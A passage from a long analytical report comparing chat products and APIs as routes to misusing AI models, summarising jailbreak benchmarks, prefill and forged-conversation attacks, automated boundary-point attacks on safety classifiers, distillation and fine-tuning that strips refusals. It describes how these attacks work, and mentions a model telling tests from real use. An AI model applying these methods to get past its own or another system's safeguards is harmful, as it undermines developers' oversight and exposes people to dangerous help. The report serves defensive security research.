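The design adds more uncertainty. The researchers sent each statement only once by each route, so some differences may be ordinary variation between two answers from the same model. They also began every request with a short instruction, which they put in the system prompt on the API but in the user's message in the browser.

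On the statements about violence, drugs and crime, which are the most relevant to misuse, GPT-4o more often rated Gemini's API as stricter than its chat product. Twenty statements are too few to establish that the API is safer, but they don't support the idea that the chat product blocks dangerous help that the API provides. Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that companies filter their public products more heavily to protect their reputations, especially on controversial subjects. If so, the extra filtering in a chat product may mostly apply to religion and politics, which would do little to stop a criminal.

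By contrast, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) found that models answering psychological questionnaires in Russian scored lower for hostility and aggression through the API than in the apps. The researchers had expected the apps to be more restrained.

The app and API tests differed in many ways. The app answers came from 15 volunteers who pasted the questionnaires into their own accounts, and these apps had memory functions. The instructions were worded differently, and some of the models were different too. For example, the volunteers used Qwen3-Max, while the API tests used another version of Qwen3. The apps' answers also correlated with the volunteers' own answers, so the apps' extra hostility may partly reflect what they had stored about the volunteers. Agreeing with a hostile statement on a questionnaire is also very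 different from helping someone commit a crime.

### The dispute over voting answers

The difference between chat products and APIs became a public dispute before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of how AI services answer voters' questions. By late October, the test covered 151,872 answers from seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

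McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that about 14% of the chatbots' October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that part of the test used its API, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit that ran the test said it got comparable results on the web.

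If the nonprofit is right, the safeguards in Claude's chat product did not prevent many of these mistakes. That would not be very surprising, because whether a model gives the right registration deadline depends largely on what it learned in training and whether it looks the date up. Filters for harmful requests are not designed to block a question about a deadline.

Anthropic's objection is still reasonable in general, because companies have put election safeguards on one route and not the other. AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation*, a report on chatbots and elections in Europe and the United States, found that the safeguards on Gemini's web version were missing from its API. This is the clearest example of a chat product with a restriction that the API lacked. Google could have added it to the API as well, so the case supports applying safeguards to both routes at least as much as it supports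 closing one.

The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) describes an earlier test of voting questions, also run through APIs, in which experts rated half of the answers inaccurate. The testers acknowledged that the web versions did not always give the same answers. Models don't always answer more freely through an API. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* recounts that when a journalist asked Claude through an API whether climate change is a hoax, Claude refused to answer and falsely suggested that there were reasonable arguments on the matter.

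### Attacks by both routes

None of these studies tried the same jailbreaks on a chat product and its API, so they don't show whether a jailbreak that works through OpenAI's API would fail in ChatGPT, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues believe theirs is the first large controlled study of whether benchmark results carry over between the two, but it included no attacks.

A useful test would send the same attacks through the chat product and the API on the same day, repeat each attack many times, and have judges rate the answers without knowing which route produced them. It would also leave account bans in place and count the accounts the testers lost on each route, because the two routes could give equally harmful answers while attackers are caught much sooner on one of them. The developer is in the best position to run this test, since only the developer can confirm that both routes use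 the same checkpoint.

Existing studies give some idea of how far a chat product limits automated use. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to control the browser with software, but it could not post their questions, so they entered them by hand. Wang and colleagues, however, built a tool that operated ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites. Their design called for about 51,000 chat questions, which they spread over 11 accounts and 11 weeks.

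To avoid burdening the services, the researchers sent no more than 150 questions in any three hours. At that pace, the 5,000 attempts in the earlier illustration would take only about four days. The researchers' questions were harmless, so the companies had little reason to ban anyone, but thousands of jailbreak attempts would give them plenty of reason. Offering a chat window without an API may slow an automated attacker, but by itself it doesn't limit attempts enough to make monitoring unnecessary.

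## Jailbreak tests that use prompts alone

Anyone with a chat account can type a message, read the answer and try again. If that is enough to get past a model's safeguards, closing the API removes only some of the ways to misuse the model. Most published jailbreak tests use an API because it is easier to automate, but many of the attacks are ordinary text that a person could paste into a chat window. The tests therefore give some idea of what a chat user could do.

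### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests developers' safeguards by having its staff pose as attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. By then, AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried to break. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

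However, some systems had become much harder to break. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons. An expert broke the first in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to invent a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

These times vary greatly even within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies gives the example of a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Times also differed widely between developers, and the latest model from one might take 30 minutes while the latest from another took five hours. Davies considers time a rough measure, and it must depend partly on the attacker, but a thirtyfold difference within one model is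 too large to attribute to variation in a tester's performance from day to day.

AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences. More capable models were barely harder to break. In data from a public contest, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. A monitoring model built to catch questions about pathogens may not stop requests that help with fraud. AISI also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

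AISI does not say whether its testers obtained these times in chat products or through APIs. The team has worked on both ChatGPT Agent, a feature of OpenAI's chat product, and Anthropic's classifiers. An attacker could type for seven hours in a chat window, but one with an ordinary account would also have to avoid a ban for that long.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has tried to express the difficulty of jailbreaking in dollars. For their *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

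The researchers ran the attacks through the developers' APIs in June and July 2026. They first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. If an attack worked on at least half of the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 more. If it passed again, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

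Automated judges counted an answer as a successful jailbreak only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough harmful detail. Compared with human labels for 600 answers, the judges wrongly marked 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The true number of jailbreaks may therefore be higher than the table shows. The lower bound for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

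| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For cybersecurity alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24. All these estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

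An attacker could break the two weaker models without the volume of attempts that an API allows. About one in 16 random attacks was universal against Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A patient person with a list of such attacks could find one that worked by trying them by hand. But some of the attacks set the system prompt or inserted made-up earlier turns in the conversation, which a chat user cannot do, so fewer might work in a chat product.

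The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good results, but they don't rule out a universal jailbreak. Even if about 0.3% of the random attacks the software could generate were universal, a sample of 1,000 could miss them all. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a particular model over many queries, which can work better against strong defences.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, is at the other extreme. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that attackers with little skill could get past its built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. One public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged, and anyone with API access could use it.

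### Single answers that get through

A model with no known universal jailbreak may still answer some harmful requests. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and later Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. The requests ranged from insults and copyright infringement to malware and the exploitation of children.

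An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks. In one type, it reworded a request once to make it more persuasive. In another, it searched for a better wording over up to three rounds, guided by the target's answers. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful. The table shows the number of successes out of 7,826 for each type of attack.

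| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive rewording | 235 (3.0%) | 33 (0.4%) | 597 (7.6%) |
| Adaptive search | 667 (8.5%) | 393 (5.0%) | 685 (8.8%) |

Simple disguises, such as ciphers and fixed role-play templates, almost never worked. They succeeded 80 times in 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 17 times in the same number of attempts against Fable 5. Franco did not try them on Fable 5.1.

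Surprisingly, the newest model did worst. Part of the increase may have come from the attacking model, because Franco used a newer one against Fable 5.1 than against the other two and did not repeat the Fable 5 test with it.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, which does not conflict with Franco's results because the two studies measured different things. FAR.AI tested whether a single attack would work on most requests in a dangerous field. Franco measured how often any of many attacks would get an answer to one request, and included much milder harms. On cybersecurity, the one field that clearly appears in both studies, Franco's two main types of attack succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.3% against Fable 5. Someone who needs help with every stage of an intrusion would struggle at either rate, but someone who wants one abusive message might not.

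Franco's tests ran through an API gateway, without the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of a finished product. Those safeguards would probably lower the success rates. But the attacks need few of an API's advantages. A persuasive rewording takes one message, and most of the successful adaptive searches succeeded within the first two rounds. A person could copy prompts from an open-weight model into a chat window.

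Some attacks still succeed against more recent models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and holds public jailbreak contests, reports the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the figure is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%.

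Gray Swan also held a contest that month in which people attacked 24 models whose names were hidden. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Because the models were anonymous, the contest did not test ChatGPT or any other branded chat product. Even the lowest rate could matter in a chat product, since 150 attempts at 0.3% would give a user a 36% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent and the user did not lose the account.

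MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026). It tested eight open-weight systems with 264 prompts, first in plain form and then using 11 types of single-message attack. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% with the plain prompts to 18.65% with the attacks.

Results varied widely around that average. Among the three systems with 31 billion parameters or fewer, the share of unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points. Three of the five larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain prompts, perhaps because they detected the form of a jailbreak or failed to interpret the disguised request. The benchmark did not include any closed model, either in a chat product or through an API, so it provides little evidence about products where the developer adds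 classifiers around the model.

### Why success rates mislead

An attack's success rate can vary widely depending on what counts as success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight known attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests for each. One attack translated the requests into less common languages. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96%) when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only four (2.7%) when a stricter judge also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing.

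The researchers read 50 of one model's answers. In 31 of them, the model only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, counted 94 successes for the translation attack, which is between the other two judges' counts. But for an attack based on fiction, it counted none, while the strict judge counted 56. Researchers who use only one of these judges could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which attack is most dangerous.

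Franco's results also depend on the judging rule. If a harmful verdict from one of the five judges counts as a break, Opus 4.8 is slightly easier to break than Fable 5.1, at 10.4% against 9.9%. If all five judges must agree, Fable 5.1 is about three times as easy to break, at 4.1% against 1.4%. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, so its place in the ranking is more reliable.

An attack's success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that repeatedly reworded the request beat the fiction attack by 32 percentage points. When they limited both attacks to five answers per request and the rewording attack to a single line of search, the fiction attack won by 50 points.

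They also sent the 50 requests unaltered, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2, a model from 2023. With one try per request, the strict judge found no successes. With 100 tries per request, it found at least one success for half of them, though some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. A chat user can also repeat a request, but a current product has classifiers and account reviews, which a small model running on a researcher's computer lacks.

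Published jailbreak success rates often can't be compared because studies count attempts differently. Gray Swan's contest counts each message as an attempt, whereas Franco counts a whole adaptive search as one. A 5% success rate per message means much more exposure than a 5% rate per search.

Extended conversations can raise or lower the success rate of jailbreaks. Cisco's *proprietary problems* tested 15 closed models, apparently through APIs, using both single messages and extended conversations. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19% with single messages to 11.16% in conversations, and against GPT-5.4 from 2.74% to 24.68%. Conversations worked less well than single messages against three of Amazon's Nova models. The success rate of conversations against Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on. Cisco sells AI security products and has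 an interest in finding weaknesses, but such a large difference between settings is a good reason to check which version of a model a study used.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it often gives no answer. In Franco's main comparison, Fable 5 returned an empty answer to about 44% of the attacks, and Opus 4.8 to 9%. Among the adaptive searches that got an answer, the success rates were almost the same, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Some of the empty answers may have been classifier blocks. A block prevents misuse as well as a refusal does, so Fable 5's lower overall rate is still an advantage.

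A system that blocks harmful requests may also block harmless ones from honest users. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) addresses this with an index that gives models credit for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. If it only credited refusals, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. The index tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints and open-weight models without added classifiers, so it compares complete hosted services with bare models.

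Jailbreak test results can go out of date within weeks. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows how models respond to a fixed set of 542 biology prompts. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

### Tests on consumer websites

Few researchers have published jailbreak tests of the consumer websites themselves. The best-known example is from early 2025, when Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried jailbreaks on 17 generative AI web products. All were vulnerable to some extent, and many could be jailbroken with a single message.

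The study is now mainly of historical interest, because Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their layered defences against biological misuse later that year and developers have since replaced most of the models tested. But it showed that people could jailbreak a finished web product, with whatever filters its developer had added, using only typed prompts.

### What separates strong defences from weak ones

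In FAR.AI's tests, the attacker reached all four models through an API. Two broke easily and two held, so a developer can offer an API and still defend well against these attacks. The model in Davies's talk also supports this. It took five hours to break for biology and 10 minutes for other harms, and the difference came from which harms its developer had chosen to defend against.

Ten of FAR.AI's expert-designed attacks were universal for biology against Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number of universal attacks stayed about the same or rose. FAR.AI doesn't say what changed, but the pattern would fit a defence aimed at biology.

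The clearest evidence for classifiers comes from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for which SecureBio tested several versions of the same model that OpenAI supplied with different safeguards. One task asked for help evading the checks that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. A version with its biological classifiers off refused only 2.1% of the requests, while the system with OpenAI's full safeguards on blocked all of them.

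After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused all the requests even without the classifiers. SecureBio still wants both the refusals and the classifiers, because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers and OpenAI might turn them off for trusted customers. The 100% figure shows that the classifiers recognised the subject, but the task did not use jailbreaks, so it did not test whether they would withstand a determined attack. Even so, the difference between 2.1% and 100% came from safeguards that a developer can apply to either a chat product or an API.

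Timm and colleagues also credit such layers for the strength of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of defence with ChatGPT Agent that July. Both companies then had more than a year to find and fix weaknesses.

The form of access matters more when it removes safeguards. AISI found open-weight models especially hard to defend, and it also warns about fine-tuning services and interfaces that lack some of the usual safeguards. An ordinary API with the same classifiers as the chat product does not have that problem, though its extra controls may help an attacker in other ways.

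If a model is poorly defended, many typed jailbreaks would still be available to chat users after the company withheld the API. Withholding it would slow the search for new jailbreaks, but someone who found a working prompt elsewhere could paste it into the chat window. For a well-defended model, withholding the API might do little about the easiest route to harmful help, which could be another company's product. In July 2026, someone Claude Fable 5 had refused could turn to Grok 4.5, for which a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find.

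## What the extra controls of an API add

In FAR.AI's tests, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attacks that set the system prompt or made up earlier turns of the conversation, so an API's extra controls do not get attackers past every defence. They may still help against weaker ones. Chat users can try typed jailbreaks too, so a control adds only what it achieves beyond those, and comparing an attack that uses it with a plain request would overstate its value.

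### The system prompt

Developers train models to follow the system prompt closely so that businesses can adapt them to their own work. An attacker with API access can write the system prompt and use its authority to give the model a false setting, such as a licensed laboratory. A chat user can make the same claim, but only in a message that the model reads after the developer's instructions.

Researchers rarely measure the effect of this control alone. FAR.AI mixed it with dozens of other techniques, but Anthropic's automated audits score compliance with harmful developer instructions separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also reports that the model could often distinguish tests from real use, and that this may have modestly reduced its cooperation with harmful system prompts. Real attackers might therefore get slightly more cooperation than the audits found.

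Customers still write the system prompt on Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic would find it hard to remove this control, because customers use it to turn a general model into a tutor or a claims assistant.

### Prefill

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. Refusals usually begin in the first few words. Prefill lets an attacker write a cooperative opening to the answer, so that the model continues from past the point where it would normally refuse.

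Prefilling a model's response has ordinary uses. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping introductions, enforcing a data format and keeping a character consistent in role-play.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured what prefill adds on small open-weight models. They tested two research safeguards meant to survive tampering. TAR simulates harmful retraining while the model is learning to refuse, so that the refusals persist. SEAM makes harmful retraining damage the model's general abilities.

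The researchers used two attacks that need no retraining. One was a single fixed prefill, and the other, called abliteration, edits the weights to remove a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. They reported that, across models and test sets, the attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The table gives the results, as judged by another language model, for the safeguarded versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

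| Test set | Safeguard | No attack | Prefill | Weight edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

Most of the increase came from the weight edit, which an API customer cannot make. Prefill alone added at most nine percentage points, and in one case the rate fell slightly. Prefill had more effect on some smaller models. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, it raised the rate from 3% to 20% with SEAM and from 16% to 37% with neither safeguard.

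This comparison favors the weight edit over prefill, though. For each request, Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the weight edit on the 8B model and counted a success if any of them worked, but they tried only one prefill. A single weight edit chosen at random broke SEAM on 4% or 5% of requests, fewer than prefill did. An API attacker could also try many different prefills, so the gains in the table probably understate what prefill can do.

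Tests on hosted models also found a modest effect. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, tried prefill on 11 models from four providers. Three blocked it at the API. All the models that accepted prefill were vulnerable to some extent. The highest success rate was 15.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Anthropic stopped accepting prefill with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In the model's system card, Anthropic described prefill as "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models" but attributed its removal only to "a change to our API", though misuse may have been the reason. The restriction also covers customers who reach Claude through other companies' clouds. Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, reported in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that it had to change its product because Claude 4.6 and later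 models did not support prefill by any of those routes.

### Message roles and invented answers

An API customer can get a similar effect without prefill. The customer's software labels each message it sends as system, user or assistant, so it can write an assistant message in which the model appears to have already agreed to help.

*MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks of this kind on five chatbots and two APIs, using 440 requests in 44 categories. The APIs served GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The study also tested persuasive rewording, which any chat user could type, and then combined the two attacks.

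| Method | GPT-4.1 API | Claude Opus 4 API |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 23.4% | 23.6% |
| False message roles | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Persuasive rewording | 67.5% | 38.4% |
| Both | 75.0% | 61.6% |

False roles more than doubled the success rate of a plain request. Compared with persuasive rewording alone, adding false roles raised the success rate by only 7.5 points on GPT-4.1, but by 23.2 points on Claude Opus 4.

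These rates are rough. Some of the requests were mild, such as drafting a lease, which helps explain why almost a quarter of all requests worked without any attack. When the researchers checked a sample of supposed successes by hand, 16% of those from false roles and 40% of those from persuasive rewording had actually failed. Rewording's lead on GPT-4.1 might therefore disappear with a better judge.

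The five chatbots ran open-weight models on Poe and HuggingChat, two websites that offer models from several developers. Special markers in a model's input separate one speaker's turn from the next. These markers are public for open-weight models, and the websites did not remove them from users' messages, so a user could fake a change of speaker from an ordinary chat window. The success rate against Llama 3.1 405B on Poe rose from 13.6% to 94.1%.

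Zhu and colleagues concluded that the attack would not work on chatbots with proprietary models, because outsiders do not know the markers. ChatGPT and Claude.ai users would therefore be unable to use this method, while API customers could get the same effect by setting the role labels. The study did not test GPT-4.1 or Claude in their own chat products, so the table does not directly compare chat access with API access.

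APIs still accept messages labelled by speaker, so a user can supply a false conversation history. Anthropic calls this full-turn prefill and considers it weaker than supplying the opening words of an unfinished answer. It reported that the technique could induce Claude Opus 4.6 to cooperate with misuse, though less than with other models.

### Edits around the model's reasoning

Customers can also edit a genuine conversation partway through. Recent Claude models reason before they answer, and the API returns this reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block" that the customer can't read directly. The customer's software sends the block back with the next message so that the model can build on its earlier work. But according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, someone who edited the part of the conversation before the block could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it.

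Anthropic has closed this route in stages. The API now returns an error if a thinking block comes back with a system prompt, tools or earlier messages that differ from those that produced it. On Claude Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, this check applies to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every account, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

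In this case Anthropic said it wants to make distillation harder, because a model's reasoning is especially useful for training another model. It also tied several models' thinking blocks to the account that created them, so that a distiller whose account it bans can't easily continue from a new one.

The rule does much less to stop jailbreaks. A customer can have the affected thinking blocks dropped, and the edited request then goes through. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* developer documentation also explains how to add a turn written by another company's model. An attacker can apparently still show Claude an answer it never gave, as long as the attack doesn't depend on Claude's earlier reasoning.

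Honest customers can now run into errors when their applications shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools during a task, as many do. Anthropic has added approved ways to make each of these edits.

According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers also can no longer turn off the model's reasoning or force it to use a particular tool. In its audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had found that the model was more likely to comply with harmful requests when reasoning was off or when the customer set its effort to low. Keeping reasoning on may therefore reduce misuse, although customers can still lower the effort, and Anthropic does not give reducing misuse as its reason for the change.

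### Token probabilities

At each step, a model calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Some APIs have returned the highest of these probabilities, which customers use, for example, to judge how confident the model is when it sorts documents.

An attacker can use the probabilities of the model's next words to measure progress. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the chance of a cooperative first word from 0.01% to 0.1%. The model will still refuse almost every time, and a chat user would conclude the change had failed. Someone who can see the probabilities knows that it helped and can build on it.

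Researchers have built several automated jailbreaks that rely on token probabilities. But Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the classifiers in the strongest deployed defences reveal only whether they flagged a request. Token probabilities are therefore more useful against a model's own refusals than against the classifiers around it.

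Researchers once used these numbers to recover part of the models themselves. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a model's last layer, which turns h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Even with 100,000 tokens, the scores can vary in only h independent ways. With enough outputs, an outsider can work out h and then the layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates. The researchers recovered this layer from two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and OpenAI and Google then restricted their APIs. One layer is far from a working copy of a model, so the result had little direct bearing on misuse.

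### Automated attacks at volume

An attacker who learns only whether a classifier flagged a request needs many more attempts, but Davies and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, showed that such an attacker can still succeed. Their boundary point attack searches for text that stops a classifier from flagging the harmful question after it.

At the start of such a search, the classifier flags everything, so the attacker can't tell a good candidate from a bad one. The researchers solved this by starting with easier versions of the question and moving towards the real one as their candidates improved. They focused on versions that only some candidates got past the classifier, because only those versions showed which candidates were better.

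The researchers ran the attack in November 2025 against the biology classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They then scored the models' answers to new questions by how much of the required technical detail each answer contained.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score before the attack | 0% | 0% |
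| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average score with simple follow-up prompting | 68% | Not reported |

The Claude averages exclude empty answers. AISI believes this was the first fully automated attack to produce a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers, which had earlier failed completely only once in 3,700 hours of human attempts.

Query volume alone would not have been enough. In a simpler test against a classifier built on GPT-4.1 nano, the full method needed 25,000 to 30,000 queries, while trying random text never succeeded. The few hundred dollars also leave out most of the effort. The method took months to develop, and according to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The attack also relied on a separate jailbreak, found by a person, to get past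 the models' own refusals.

The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, which real attackers would not have. Even at the low ban rate of 0.01% per attempt used in the earlier illustration, an attacker making 660,000 queries would lose about 66 accounts.

Running this search's 660,000 queries through a chat product would take about 18 months at the pace of Wang and colleagues' browser tool. But the resulting text also works on questions it was not built for, so others could paste it into a chat product that used a similar classifier. The researchers did not test this.

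Davies and colleagues argue that developers can't solve the problem just by improving the classifier, because an attacker can use the same method to search for the new classifier's boundary. They recommend monitoring many requests together. A single query in the attack may look like nonsense, but hundreds of thousands of similar queries, many of them flagged, form an obvious pattern. Both companies have since reproduced the attack and built defences against it. A developer can watch for such patterns on an API as well as in a chat product, though it has less data to examine when it doesn't store a customer's requests.

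### Distillation

Distillation also takes a large number of requests. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. When an outsider does it, the copy can gain some of the original model's abilities but not its classifiers, monitoring or account bans. If the outsider then publishes the weights, nobody can impose those safeguards later.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the exchanges targeted coding and tool use.

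Covering the accusation, Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice begins". Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method but objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms. It competes with the companies it accused, and the figures come from its own records. The case against DeepSeek looks weakest on volume, since 150,000 exchanges are less than 1% of the total and a company that regularly tested its models against Claude would also generate a lot of traffic.

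The figures also do not measure how much dangerous ability the copies gained. Skill at coding and using tools could help with cyberattacks but would be much less useful for making a biological weapon.

Withholding the API might not have prevented these campaigns. They averaged about 700 exchanges per account, which one person could reach in a chat product within weeks. Wang and colleagues designed a browser tool to collect about 4,600 answers per account. At that rate, 24,000 chat accounts could have supplied more than 100 million answers. An API probably gives a distiller better material, because the customer's software can define tools and record every step of a task. But the distillers depended on thousands of accounts, and a developer can make accounts harder to get for both chat and the API.

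### An API without these controls

An AI developer could restrict its API more than Anthropic has by writing the system prompt itself, accepting only conversations whose earlier turns it had verified, and returning only text. Customers of such an API could send the model little beyond what a chat user could type. Preserved thinking shows that checking a conversation's history is technically possible.

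Such an API would still let software act on the answers. A program could run code the model had written, send back the error message and ask for a correction, repeatedly and without anyone at the keyboard. This could matter a lot in a cyberattack. However, coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code already do the same thing, so this ability does not clearly distinguish an API from the developer's own products. The main advantage over a plain chat window is that the work takes less of a person's time and attention.

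The remaining differences would be in volume and in what the developer can see, and the developer can change both through quotas and user identifiers without closing the API. Few companies would buy the locked API, though, because most pay for an API so they can write their own instructions and manage their own conversations. Those controls also let an attacker supply a false setting or an invented answer.

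## Removing safeguards through fine-tuning services

An API customer who writes the system prompt or invents earlier turns is still using a model that its developer trained to refuse harmful requests, but a fine-tuning customer can change that training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI about $0.20 to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples designed to remove its refusals, after which it answered almost any harmful request. They also found that training on ordinary, harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

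A typed jailbreak has to get past the refusal in every conversation. Fine-tuning does the work once, and the customer can then use the altered model for as long as the developer keeps serving it. If the training removes the refusals completely, the result is a helpful-only model, a version that answers harmful requests as readily as harmless ones. (Developers make such models themselves to measure the most that a model could do for an attacker.)

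### Why refusals come off and knowledge stays

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Refusal training comes later and mostly teaches the model when to withhold that knowledge, but erases little of it. Kuo and colleagues concluded that the tamper-resistant safeguards they tested on open-weight models also left the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place.

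Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, measured how much depends on the first few words of an answer. They split the chance of a harmful answer into two parts, according to whether the answer opens with a refusal:

P(harmful) = P(harmful | refusal) × P(refusal) + P(harmful | no refusal) × P(no refusal).

They then gave 300 harmful requests to versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and forced the replies to begin with either agreement or refusal to see how the models would continue.

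| Version of the model | Opens with a refusal | Harmful after a refusal | Harmful after another opening | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 4% | 87% | 9% |
| Trained to open by agreeing | 13% | 3% | 86% | 56% |
| Trained to refuse, then comply | 86% | 65% | 87% | 56% |
| Trained on openly harmful answers | 4% | 78% | 97% | 96% |

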